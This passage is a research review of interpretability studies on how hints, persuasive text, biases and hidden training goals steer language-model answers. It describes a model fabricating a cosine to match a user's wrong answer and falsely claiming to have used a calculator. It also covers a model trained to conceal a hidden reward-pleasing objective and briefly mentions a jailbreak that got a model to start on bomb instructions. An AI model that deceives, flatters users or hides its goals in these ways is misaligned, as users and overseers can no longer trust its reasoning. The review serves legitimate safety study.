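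| Correct despite persuasion, before | 53.7% | 67.6% | 48.8% | 52.4% |
| Correct despite persuasion, after | 75.1% | 79.9% | 90.1% | 75.1% |
| Plain answers unchanged | 95.2% | 95.7% | 96.4% | 95.2% |
| Manipulated page chosen, before | 83.7% | 51.6% | 47.1% | 51.6% |
| Manipulated page chosen, after | 36.6% | 22.9% | 2.0% | 19.6% |
| Choices among clean pages unchanged | 75.2% | 82.4% | 68.0% | 79.1% |

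Applying the same kind of correction to randomly chosen heads in the same layers had almost no effect on the factual questions, which supports the claim that the decision heads matter. The correction also worked on kinds of argument not used in training. When the researchers left out one of the three types of passage during training, accuracy on that type still rose by 8.5 to 45 points.

The model originally answered every plain question in this test correctly, so any answer that the correction changes becomes an error. For Llama, the correction fixes about 21 of every 100 answers to persuasive prompts and spoils about 5 of every 100 answers to plain ones, so it fixes more answers than it spoils only if more than about 18% of the prompts contain a misleading passage. For OLMo, the threshold is about 8%. These are rough estimates because the test sets are small. In the search task, the correction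 changed between 18% and 32% of choices among pages that nobody had manipulated, which would be hard to accept in a real search tool.

The correction may have another drawback that the experiments did not measure. Every passage in the training data argues for a wrong answer, so the correction could work by making the model avoid whatever option a passage supports. The decision heads also help the model change its answer when new evidence justifies it. Researchers could test for this problem by giving the corrected model passages that argue for the right answer to questions it would otherwise get wrong.

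### Two routes to the same heads

Chen and colleagues' opinion heads act on the last token, whereas Sun and colleagues find that persuasion changes the option tokens. In both accounts, a few heads in the middle layers perform the final stage, retrieving whichever option they have been directed to. The depth of this stage is also roughly the same, since retrieval begins at layer 17 in Llama-3.1-8B and the main decision head of Llama-3-8B is in layer 17.

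The persuasive passage changes the attention score $r_q^\top W_{QK}\, r_j$ through $r_j$, which affects how well each option matches the head's query, while the opinion changes it through $r_q$, which affects the query itself.

These explanations seem to describe two compatible routes, and the order of the prompt helps show why. The persuasive passages come before the options, so they can alter the option tokens. In Chen and colleagues' two-round conversations, the user's opinion comes after the options, so it can act only through later tokens. Mostly the same opinion heads carried it in those conversations.

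Under the rank-one approximation, the last token can only sharpen or flatten the head's preference, so an opinion that comes after the options could never redirect the head. Models do change their answers in such conversations, so either the last token's query carries information about a particular option, as it does in Chinchilla's correct letter heads, or other heads make the switch. The approximation probably works well for persuasive passages because their effect lies mostly in the option tokens.

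When the misleading text comes first, it can act through both routes, and nobody has measured how much each contributes. The eight earlier heads have incomplete effects, so the text could also be acting through the last token. The last token shows little sign of the chosen option before head 24 acts, but this does not rule that out, because the researchers looked only in the three dimensions of that head's output. A reference such as "the option the user named" could be present in another form.

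An experiment could test whether a misleading sentence acts through the options or the last token by using one model and one set of questions, with the sentence placed either before or after the options. In each hinted run, the researcher would replace a decision head's keys at the option tokens with those from the plain run, leaving its query unchanged, and then separately replace only the query. The effect runs through the options if replacing the keys alone restores the correct answer, and through the last token if replacing the query alone does. When the sentence comes after the options, replacing the keys should have no effect because the option tokens don't differ between the runs, which provides a check on the method. Neither group reports this comparison, and their attention patches can't substitute for it because an attention pattern depends on the query and the keys together.

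### Without a list of options

The main limit on these findings is the multiple-choice format. A decision head copies a code for one of four options, and an open question has no option tokens to hold that code or receive the routing feature. Many of the opinion heads carried over to free-form trivia questions, but Sun and colleagues did not test their decision heads on open questions and leave open whether the same circuit operates there. Their models also had to reply with a single letter, so they could not reason in writing.

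Earlier work on open prompts suggests a different process. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) studied prompts that contain a false statement and leave a missing word for the model to supply. One mechanism retrieves the true fact, while another repeats the false word from the prompt. According to Sun and colleagues, separate sets of attention heads in that work push directly for the true and the false word. If so, the two answers compete in the output, whereas a decision head passes on only the option it selects. Ortu and colleagues could also change a mechanism's strength by altering attention at certain positions, so attention matters in both accounts.

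But that division of labour may not hold in newer models. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced the main results in GPT-2 and Pythia 6.9B but found much less specialisation among the attention heads of Llama 3.1 8B.

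## Working backwards from a suggested answer in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Most of the experiments on attention heads required the model to answer immediately, so they show little about how a hint affects written reasoning. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The paper used attribution graphs, each of which maps the influences on a single token. In one reply to a maths question, the user's suggested answer determined a number that the model wrote several steps before its conclusion.

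### How an attribution graph is built

A single neuron in an MLP layer usually responds to several unrelated things, so a map of neurons would be hard to read. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on the method, replace the MLP layers with a second network called a cross-layer transcoder. They train it to produce the same outputs from parts that are easier to interpret, which they call features. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

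$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'} .$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ holds the activations of the features that read from it, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the transcoder's estimate of the MLP output. The JumpReLU function sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training favours accurate estimates but penalises using many features at once, so only around a hundred are active at each token. The transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features. Researchers label a feature by reading the passages that activate it most.

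In a small 18-layer model, replacing the MLP layers with even the largest transcoder led to the same next token on only 50% of test prompts. For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore add error terms, which supply whatever the transcoder missed at each layer and position. They also hold the attention patterns fixed at their values in the original run. These changes guarantee that the replacement gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt, so the match doesn't show that both reach the output in the same way.

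With attention fixed, the influence of one feature on another is simple to calculate. The contribution of a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection. A source with an activation of 2 and a connection of 1.5 contributes 3, and the target's input is the sum of all such contributions. These contributions are the edges of the graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs.

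The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues prune it to the nodes and edges that most affect the output, which typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about a fifth. Hundreds of nodes often remain, and researchers group those with similar meanings by hand.

One of the simpler graphs is for the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote that answer. Since the graph describes the replacement model, it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing features in Haiku. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

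### Three routes to the same digit

The paper's section on chains of thought compares three short maths problems. In each, the user asks Haiku to find the floor of a number (the number rounded down to a whole number) and to think step by step but briefly. In two of them, the user adds "I worked it out by hand and got 4" and asks for confirmation. In all three replies, Haiku writes an 8 right after a decimal point, and the researchers built a graph for each 8.

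| Problem | User's answer | Value Haiku writes | Haiku's answer | Main features behind the 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| floor(5 × √0.64) | 4 | √0.64 = 0.8 | 4 | 64; square root; "√64 → 8" |
| floor(5 × cos(23423)) | None | cos(23423) ≈ −0.8939 | −5 | 0; decimals that start with 0 |
| floor(5 × cos(23423)) | 4 | cos(23423) ≈ 0.8 | 4 | 4; 5; division by 5; "4/5 → 0.8" |

In the square-root problem, the written reasoning matches the graph. Features for 64 and for square roots activate features for the square root of 64, which promote the 8. The prompt includes the user's answer, but the graph shows no effect of it on this step.

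The cosine is too hard for Haiku to calculate directly. Without a suggested answer, Haiku writes that it used a calculator, which it didn't have, and gives a value to four decimal places. The graph contains no sign of a calculation. Lindsey and colleagues call this bullshitting, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of making something up without regard for whether it is true. Their evidence is weaker here than in the other two cases because it rests on what the graph does not show. They note that Haiku could be using knowledge that the graph misses, such as the fact that cosines of random numbers are often close to 1 or −1.

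In the last two rows, Haiku answers −5 to the plain prompt and 4 to the hinted one, so this is a motivated case. Both answers are wrong if the angle is in radians, as is usual in mathematics, because the cosine is then about 0.755 and the correct answer is 3. The user's 4 would be right for 23,423 degrees, which is equivalent to 23 degrees and has a cosine of about 0.92, but Haiku doesn't write that value either.

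### The backward step

With the user's answer in the prompt, Haiku first correctly states that a cosine lies between −1 and 1, that multiplying it by 5 gives a number between −5 and 5, and that the floor function rounds down. It then writes that the cosine is about 0.8, multiplies by 5 to get 4, rounds 4 down to 4, and tells the user that this confirms their calculation.

When Haiku reaches the digit after "0.", the user's 4 and the planned multiplication by 5 are both already in the text. The graph shows features for these two numbers feeding features for division, which lead to the 8. In effect, Haiku solves the next step of its own reasoning for the unknown cosine $c$:

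$$5c = 4 \quad\Rightarrow\quad c = \tfrac{4}{5} = 0.8 .$$

The rest of the calculation is correct, so a reader who checks the arithmetic would find only one unsupported number, 0.8. The reply mentions the user's calculation but presents it as independently confirmed, when the model derived 0.8 from the user's result.

To test the graph, Lindsey and colleagues inhibited each of the five main groups of features in Haiku (those for 4, 5, division by 5, "4/5 → 0.8" and the output 8) by setting it to −5 times its normal activation. Without inhibition, 8 had a 67% probability of being the next token. This fell to 9% in one test, and 8 dropped out of the six most likely tokens in the other four. In three tests, 4 became the most likely token, with a probability of 80% to 97%. Haiku may have copied the user's number once it could no longer divide, although a cosine of 0.4 would lead to an answer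 of 2 rather than the user's 4.

These tests show that the features matter, but they put the model in an unnatural state by making feature activations negative, which never happens in an ordinary run. The researchers also held the earlier layers fixed during each test, so some of the agreement between the graph and the changes in other features is automatic. They consider changes in the model's output the best evidence.

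A simpler test only required editing the prompt. When the user claimed a different result, Haiku wrote a different cosine.

| User's answer | Cosine Haiku writes | 5 × cosine | Haiku's answer to the cosine problem | Haiku's answer to the square-root problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The original case would be fairly weak evidence without the other three. Any cosine from 0.8 up to just below 1 gives an answer of 4, and about 41% of the positive cosines of random angles fall in that range. Haiku could have guessed 0.8 without using the user's answer. It is much less likely to have guessed 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 by chance, each when the user suggested the matching answer.

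If the user suggests 1, any cosine from 0.2 to just below 0.4 would give that answer, because the last step rounds down. Yet Haiku chose the exact quotient in all four cases. This is consistent with the division features in the graph and suggests that Haiku inverted the multiplication but not the rounding.

The hint changes the cosine that Haiku writes before its final answer. Haiku gets this value through an operation it never writes down, and the value contains a digit that appears nowhere in the prompt. Copying alone can't explain this, because a model that only copied the hint could write any cosine and still end with the user's answer. The behaviour alone shows that the cosine depends on the hint, and the graph and the inhibition tests add evidence that Haiku gets it by dividing the hinted answer by 5.

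Working backwards here doesn't require a detailed plan. The target, 4, is in the prompt, the multiplication by 5 is in the text Haiku has just written, and dividing 4 by 5 takes one step. The features labelled "4/5 → 0.8" may be little more than a memorised fact.

When the user suggests 3, Haiku's final answer happens to be correct, even though its cosine of 0.6 is wrong. Studies that use only wrong hints would exclude this case, and a monitor that checks only final answers would not detect the error.

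The square-root problem serves as a control because the same false suggestions never changed Haiku's answer. Haiku noted that its result differed from the user's, checked it, and returned to 4. In two of the three replies, it also falsely wrote that its original calculation had been incorrect. A detector that looks for concessions to the user could therefore flag a reply in which the hint didn't change the answer.

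### Why Haiku uses the suggested answer at all

The graph shows how Haiku gets from 4 to 0.8, but not why it uses the user's 4. Both problems with a suggested answer contain the same sentence about working it out by hand, yet Haiku takes the square root of 64 in one and divides the user's result by 5 in the other. The cause of this difference lies outside the graph. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that features for sycophancy or for using hints may be involved, but they have no evidence for this.

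Attribution graphs hold attention fixed, so they show what content heads copy but not why the heads attend to one token rather than another. This is a serious limitation for research on hints, since Sun and colleagues found that persuasive passages work mainly by redirecting the attention of decision heads to another option.

Another case study in the same paper shows that the effect of changing a model's features can depend on whether its attention patterns are held fixed. A user tricks Haiku into starting to give instructions for making a bomb, and Haiku stops at the beginning of a new sentence. When the researchers set features for new sentences to zero and kept attention patterns fixed, Haiku mostly refused outright. When the change could also affect attention, Haiku went on giving instructions.

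The method is also poorly suited to ordinary multiple-choice hints. If the output repeats a word from the prompt, the graph mostly shows a direct edge from that word to the output. If the answer to a question is B, the graph can show that the model attends to option B but not how it chose it. A graph would therefore reveal little about a model that answers B after reading "I believe the answer is (B)". The cosine problem works better because the model has to use the hint in a calculation before it produces the traced digit.

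### How far one case goes

The evidence for backward reasoning comes from one model and one problem with four suggested answers. Lindsey and colleagues describe the example as somewhat artificial, and they already had a good idea of what they would find when they traced it. They say their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and the published cases are among the successes. That figure covers many kinds of prompt, so it does not estimate how often the method could detect motivated reasoning. The example also does not show how often Haiku works backwards when it follows a hint.

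The method is also harder to apply to long reasoning. Each graph explains a single token, and a conclusion reached over several paragraphs may not depend on any one token. The researchers had not applied the method to prompts longer than about a hundred tokens, and the graphs lose information at every step they trace. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, says that understanding the circuits takes a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words. Current reasoning models write thousands of words. Some newer detectors of faulty or misleading reasoning automate part of this work with small graphs for individual steps or sentences. Examples include those in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) and *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*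 (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026).

The error terms are another limit, because the graph doesn't show where they come from. Lindsey and colleagues report that these terms contribute significantly even in the examples they chose to publish. Finding a suspicious mechanism in a graph can therefore justify further tests, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that the model has none. The researchers make the same point about safety audits, including audits for the hidden goals they study elsewhere in the paper.

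### Later attempts

No published study seems to have repeated the suggested-answer case in open-weight models or newer Claude models. Mirtaheri and Belkin study motivated reasoning in open-weight models, but with probes rather than attribution graphs. The 2026 re-test of thirty models included recent Claude models, but covered only their answers and written reasoning.

Other groups have reproduced the method itself. In August 2025, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and researchers from several organisations reported that independent versions produced many of the same kinds of findings in small open-weight models. Goodfire, an interpretability company, tested its version on a GPT-2 circuit that researchers already understood, and described the test in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*. The joint August review adds that a graph records how a model handled one prompt, not the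 general procedure it follows. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not how it adds any two numbers. Likewise, the cosine graph doesn't establish that Haiku has a general procedure for working backwards from hints.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026), the closest follow-up, studies planning without hints in Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Hanna and Ameisen say that a model plans if an internal representation of a later word both causes the model to produce that word and shapes the text before it to fit. They call the second condition backward planning. Haiku appears to meet it in the cosine example, because features for the target of 4 cause the model to write a cosine value that leads to 4. The first condition is harder to assess, because the final 4 could come from the multiplication, from the prompt or from both.

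In one test, a model must continue "Someone who handles financial records is". It has to write "an" rather than "a" if the next word will be "accountant". Only the 14-billion-parameter model did well on such prompts, while the two smallest always wrote "a". In the larger models, features for "accountant" were active before the article and promoted "an". Setting these features to zero made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five corrected many errors. These effects were much weaker when the researchers held the model's other features fixed, so the planned word seems to influence the article largely through intermediate features.

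Hanna and Ameisen also tried to reproduce the paper's best-known example of planning. Given the first line of a couplet, Haiku activated features for a rhyming word such as "rabbit" before it began the second line, and these features shaped the words leading up to the rhyme. The larger Qwen models rhymed more than half of the time and often identified a rhyme in advance, but even they did not build the line around it. Backward planning in these models therefore worked over one word but not a whole line. The cosine problem falls between these two lengths, and it may be easier than the couplet because the user supplies the target.

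Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope 2* page describes ready-made transcoders, including cross-layer ones, for the open-weight Gemma 3 models, and Neuronpedia also hosts a tool that traces attention. With these tools, researchers could give one of these models the square-root and cosine problems with the same false suggestion, check whether it works backwards only on the cosine problem, and trace what leads it to attend to the user's number in one problem but not the other.

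## Biases that no hint announces

The graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku's invented cosine led back to a 4 in the user's message. Many influences on an answer can't be traced to a suggested answer in this way. A hint names an answer, whereas a bias makes some answers more likely without naming any. A bias may come from an association with a group of people, as when a name on a résumé suggests that the applicant is Black, or from a charged context, as when a user states a harmful plan before asking a question. It may also be a preference that training has left in the model, which needs no particular trigger in the prompt.

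Hints suit circuit research because researchers can change the answer letter a hint suggests or delete the hint. A first name on a résumé doesn't suggest an answer letter to look for in the activations. There is also no obvious baseline prompt, because a résumé without a name is itself unusual. If a résumé succeeds under one name and fails under another, the comparison doesn't show whether one name helped or the other hurt.

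### Building the comparison prompt

Researchers therefore have to construct a second prompt, and their choice affects what they find. In *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, Chandna, Bashir and Sen (2025) studied how GPT-2 and Llama-2 complete sentences such as "Afghan people are so", where a typical negative completion is "poor". They tried two replacements for "Afghan". "Abc" removes the nationality but leaves the sentence without a meaningful subject. "Emirati", chosen because the models showed no bias about Emiratis, keeps the sentence natural but adds its own associations. The connections within the models that seemed most important also changed with the wording of the sentence.

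*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) automated the search for such biases in hiring, loan and university admission decisions. One language model proposes attributes that might affect the decision and rewrites each application to strengthen or remove them. A judge model then checks whether the rewriting changed anything else. It rejected 42% of the proposed attributes.

The remaining biases shifted acceptance rates by about 1.5 to 6 percentage points. Accidental answer changes can be about as common, so a single changed decision is poor evidence of bias. Better evidence is more changes in one direction than the other. Suppose that, out of 1,000 pairs of applications, 50 decisions change in favour of women and 20 in favour of men. The net effect is 3 points in favour of women, but we can't tell from any one pair of answers whether its change was accidental. It is therefore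 much harder to sort individual cases into motivated and aligned for these biases than for hints.

### The nurse, the man and the mediator

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) was an early attempt to trace a bias through a language model. Its method comes from studies of medical treatments. A drug may affect a patient's health directly, but it may also do so indirectly, by causing headaches for which the patient takes aspirin, which has its own effect. In a language model, a change to the prompt corresponds to the drug, and an internal component corresponds to the aspirin.

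In their main example, the model continues "The nurse said that" with "she" 22.4% of the time and "he" 3.1% of the time. The ratio of "he" to "she", $y$, is about 0.14. When "man" replaces "nurse", the ratio rises to 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. For a component $z$, the other two effects are

$$\text{direct} = \frac{y(\text{man},\, z_{\text{nurse}})}{y(\text{nurse})} - 1, \qquad \text{indirect} = \frac{y(\text{nurse},\, z_{\text{man}})}{y(\text{nurse})} - 1 .$$

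The direct effect comes from changing "nurse" to "man" in the prompt while holding the component at its value for "nurse". The indirect effect comes from keeping "nurse" in the prompt but giving the component its value for "man". Calculating the indirect effect this way is the same as activation patching.

To study attention heads, Vig and colleagues used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", which can continue with "was caring" or "was screaming". They swapped "she" for "he" and patched the attention from the pronoun. In the smallest standard GPT-2, patching ten of the 144 heads had as much effect as patching all of them, and the first six selected were in layers 4 and 5. One influential head attended to the person who fits the stereotype, and another to the person who doesn't. Many of the other 134 heads reduced the effect, which is partly why so few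 heads could match the total.

About 4% of the neurons were enough to match the full effect in the nurse example and others like it. More than half of these were in the word embeddings or the first layer, so much of the effect starts with how the model represents the word "nurse". Patching neurons one at a time would have missed nearly all of the effect, because the separate effects in the same GPT-2 model added up to 4.0, compared with 112.3 for all neurons together.

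The comparison is weak because "man" is male by definition, whereas "nurse" is female only by stereotype. A neuron that carries grammatical gender would score highly even if it had little to do with stereotypes about nurses. Answer retrieval heads pose the same problem in sycophancy research, and Vig and colleagues had no control like the label-swapped run.

Later work has not found a small, stable circuit for social bias. Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, compared sentences about "us" and "them" in four models with up to 8 billion parameters. After further training on Shakespeare, GPT-2 Small kept 92% of its most important connections for positive statements about "us", but Llama-2 7B kept only 2%. When they kept only the top 30 connections, the bias score differed from the full model's by 61% to 86% in their preferred set-up, although they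 describe the bias as concentrated in few connections. Patching the top 1% of connections in Llama-3 8B reduced the score by 36%, compared with 10% for random connections, but also badly damaged the model's general language ability.

### Names on a résumé

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models real résumés for IT jobs, changed only the names and pronouns, and asked whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included an instruction against bias. In a simple version of the task, the gap between Black and White candidates was under 2 points in all four open-weight models. Adding the employer's name, location and a description of its culture widened the gap, from 2 to 11 points in Mistral Small 24B. Across all models, gaps reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black and female candidates. Removing the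 passages on diversity from Meta's description of its culture didn't change this.

Three commercial models showed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no, and no measurable gap when they gave reasons first. The gap returned, even with reasoning, when the prompt asked for only the top 10% of candidates. Neither a keyword search nor a review by GPT-4o found any justification that mentioned race or gender. The researchers also checked Claude 4 Sonnet's extended reasoning on 63 résumés where its decision depended on the candidate's identity, and found no mention of either there.

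In one pair, Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a résumé with a military background under the name Tamika Williams and rejected it under the name Todd Baker. It judged Williams's skills transferable, but counted the lack of modern technology experience against Baker. Either assessment would look reasonable to a CoT monitor. A single pair could differ by chance, but chance is unlikely to explain the 10-to-11-point gap over the whole set.

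Other models mention such attributes more often. Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on the same résumés and found smaller gaps, of about 3 to 5 points. GPT-4.1 mentioned one race-related attribute in 6% of its ordinary responses, while Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned it in 67.5%. But Grok sometimes mentioned an applicant's background only to call it irrelevant, so a mention is no better than silence at showing whether the attribute affected the decision.

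#### Removing race and gender

Karvonen and Marks then changed the activations of the four open-weight models. At each layer, they computed the difference between the average activations for two groups, such as prompts with Black-associated and White-associated names. After rescaling, this gave a direction $u$ of length 1. They also computed $b$, the midpoint between the two groups along that direction. During each run they replaced every activation $v$ with

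$$v' = v - \left(u^\top v - b\right)u .$$

If one group averages 4 along the direction and the other 2, the method moves every activation to 3 and leaves everything perpendicular to the direction unchanged. The researchers did this for race and gender together, at every token and layer. Setting the value to zero had left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test and usually below 1. It also worked on résumés with no names, where the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network. Without the edit, models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown and Emory. The directions came from a separate set of short invented scenarios that signalled race in other ways, so their success here is good evidence that the models were responding to race rather than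 to something else about the colleges.

The small gaps make the edit look more selective than it was. It lowered MMLU scores by 0.1 to 3.7 points. In the realistic setting, it also raised Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate from 53.5% to 67.0%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes in acceptance rate mainly to correcting bias. But the groups' rates had differed by at most 12 points, so moving them to a common rate between the old ones could not have raised the average by 13.5 points. The edit must also have made this model more lenient in general.

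The edit applies everywhere, so it shows that the gap depends on information about race and gender but doesn't show how that information reaches the decision. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (Fuentes and Mueller, 2026) tested one possible route, a direction that separates experts' statements from novices'. Adding this direction raised Gemma-2-2B's hiring rate from 50% to 75%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 25%. When users asked the model work-related questions, those described as White or Black scored higher along the direction than those described as Hispanic or Asian, but the reading level of the answers barely varied with race.

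Fuentes and Mueller call this a latent bias that tests of behaviour miss, but the paper is inconsistent about whether the differences by race are statistically significant. A strong push along a direction also doesn't show that the much smaller natural differences affect anything. In Llama-3-8B, rejected candidates often scored higher on expertise than accepted ones, so the direction does not simply measure suitability for the job.

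### Preferences left by training

When a preference is active in every conversation, no prompt without it exists to serve as a baseline, so the most useful comparison may be with the same model at an earlier stage of training. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) compared ten pairs of models before and after post-training. Post-training increased the advantage of female candidates by 396% and that of Black candidates by 413%, and worsened the penalty for disabled candidates by 152%. In Olmo-3-32B, the two versions processed these attributes almost identically in early layers and diverged in later ones.

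These percentages overstate the change in one respect, because before post-training the models' choices hardly depended on anything in the candidate's profile. Post-training also increased the weight of qualifications by 235% to 352%, so much of the increase probably reflects models learning to do the task. Relative to qualifications, the weight of disability fell, while the weights of race and gender rose somewhat.

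It is hard to tell what in ordinary post-training caused these preferences. Marks and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by creating preferences themselves. They trained a language model on documents that described invented biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. One document claimed that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate. They then trained the model to act on some of these biases and penalised it for mentioning them. According to *Diff Mining* (2026), there were 52 biases in all, and the model was used in an auditing game in which researchers tried to discover its hidden objective.

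The model also began to act on biases it had never been trained to satisfy, such as reward models' supposed liking for poems that end with a verse about the poem. This suggests a general goal of pleasing reward models, not just separate habits. Asking about the goal doesn't reveal it. In *Split Personality Training* (2026), an open replication based on Llama-3.3-70B never admitted to exploiting the biases when asked without the paper's special training method.

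Lindsey and colleagues used the same kind of attribution graphs as in the cosine case to look for the goal inside the original model. In ordinary text, one feature they found was active almost only in passages about the invented biases. It was also active in all 100 short exchanges formatted as a conversation between a human and an assistant. Without the formatting, it was active in only one, a request for a poem. The goal had thus become part of the model's Assistant persona, the character it takes on when replying to users. Five related features followed a similar pattern, though one was active in only 19% of the conversations.

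The researchers then inhibited these features and checked whether the behaviour changed.

| Behaviour | Normal run | Bias features inhibited |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a verse about the poem it has just written | About 48% | About 12% |
| Ends a list of law schools with advice to call 911 | 42% | 6% |
| Ends the same list with advice to vote | 56% | 0% |
| Names the best soup ingredient in one word | Chocolate | Vegetables |

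The soup question had a more complicated explanation than the others. Most of the support for "chocolate" came from features for things like herbs, which promoted the word directly rather than through the bias features. The bias features contributed less, but enough to decide the answer. Training had apparently left the model with both a general goal and a simple habit of adding chocolate to recipes.

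This is a favourable case for interpretability because the researchers knew the goal in advance and could look for features that responded to the training documents describing it. A preference for certain job applicants has no such description. *Diff Mining* offers a possible way to start without one, by looking for tokens whose logits changed during fine-tuning. On this kind of model, it found words such as "Kotlin" and "chocolate", each of which belongs to one of the planted biases.

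### Wrong answers under harm pressure

A charged context is easier to study because researchers can remove it from the prompt. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, wrote 129 two-option questions and put a statement of harmful intent before them. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered every question correctly without the statement but only 48.1% with it. They call this effect harm pressure and describe the work as preliminary.

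Under harm pressure, information about which answer was true survived at the option tokens, which studies of the last token would not examine. A feature that normally marks the correct option was weaker, but in 93% of cases it was still more active on the correct option than on the wrong one. However, the heads that usually copy the correct letter to the end of the prompt no longer attended to it reliably. This rules out the idea that these heads copied the right answer and a later layer reversed it.

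To explain the change in attention, Goel and colleagues used a method that Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, had introduced to fill a gap in attribution graphs. It breaks a head's attention score for option $j$ into contributions from pairs of features:

$$s_j \approx \sum_{a,b} q_a\, m_{ab}\, k_{j,b} .$$

Here $q_a$ is the activation of feature $a$ at the token where an answer is needed, $k_{j,b}$ is the activation of feature $b$ at option $j$, and $m_{ab}$ is the strength with which the head combines them. One pair, a feature for needing an answer and a feature for correctness, raises the score of the correct option. Under harm pressure, a second pair lowers that score. It consists of a refusal feature, which is usually active when the model declines a harmful request and offers something else, and a feature that detects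 harmful content. Their combined effect was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for random pairs, while the refusal feature had almost no effect when paired with the correctness feature.

When the researchers suppressed the refusal feature, accuracy rose to 93%. Suppressing the harm feature on the correct option did not reliably help, though increasing it on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%. This may be because setting a single $q_a$ to zero removes every term in the formula that contains it, whereas suppressing one harm feature leaves any others in place. Goel and colleagues likewise suggest that harm detection may be spread over several features and layers.

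The paper describes the behaviour as withholding, but the model's accuracy of 48.1% on two-option questions is close to guessing. A model that consistently avoided the correct answer would score near zero. The overall figure could combine questions the model always gets wrong with others it always gets right. Still, it is more consistent with the paper's finding that attention becomes muddled than with a strategy of giving false answers.

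The feature for correct answers may also be less general than its name suggests. A LessWrong post, *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice*, challenges this account with tests that put the options before the question. The option tokens then cannot mark which answer is correct, because the model has not yet processed the question. The tests cover only Llama 3 models, and the post acknowledges that they might miss a circuit that uses the same heads in both formats. The tests limit how far the explanation extends but do not contradict the steering results in Haiku.

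### How far the resemblance to hints goes

Harm pressure has the most in common with explicit hints. Persuasive passages work mainly through the option tokens, and a user's opinion can work through the last token. Harm pressure depends on both, because its harmful term multiplies a feature at the option tokens by a feature at the last token. In all three cases, the heads that copy an option still do so but receive the wrong directions. The three influences therefore share a type of mechanism, but nobody has shown that they share a circuit, because the studies used different models and none compared all three influences in the same model.

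A hint also pushes the model toward a particular option, while refusal pushes it away from the correct one. With two options, both lead to the same wrong answer. With four, a hint should concentrate the errors on the option it names, whereas harm pressure should spread them over all three wrong options. The questions that Goel and colleagues used cannot show this difference.

The analogy is looser for the hiring results. A résumé contains no competing answers for a decision head to copy. The edit by Karvonen and Marks also can't show whether a name directs the model's attention to a candidate's strengths or changes how later layers evaluate them, because it would work equally well in either case. The hidden goal differs again, because its features are active before the user has asked anything in particular. These features combine with features for poems, law or recipes to produce the behaviour,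 but ordinary attribution graphs don't show whether they also change where the model attends.

Post-training plays a part in all these cases. It mostly strengthened opinion heads that already existed. The base version of the model that Goel and colleagues studied answered all 129 questions correctly despite the harmful statements. They leave open whether post-training created the refusal mechanism or it, too, already existed.

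## Whether the answer is fixed before the reasoning or shifted during it

A model that reasons in writing produces hundreds of tokens before its answer. A hint might fix the answer before this reasoning starts, or it might influence the reasoning as the model writes. Claude 3.5 Haiku's backwards calculation of a cosine is a single case of a hint shaping an intermediate step. Other researchers have used larger sets of questions to study when a model settles on its answer, and their results support three different accounts.

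### Three accounts and their predictions

In post-hoc reasoning, the model's answer is already determined when the reasoning begins, and the model then writes a defence of it. In nudged reasoning, the hint makes each step slightly more favourable to the hinted answer, and these small effects add up. The remaining account, faithfulness without mention of the hint, is mainly about the text. An explanation is faithful if it matches the process that produced the answer. On this account, the written steps carry the hint's effect to the answer and omit only its source.

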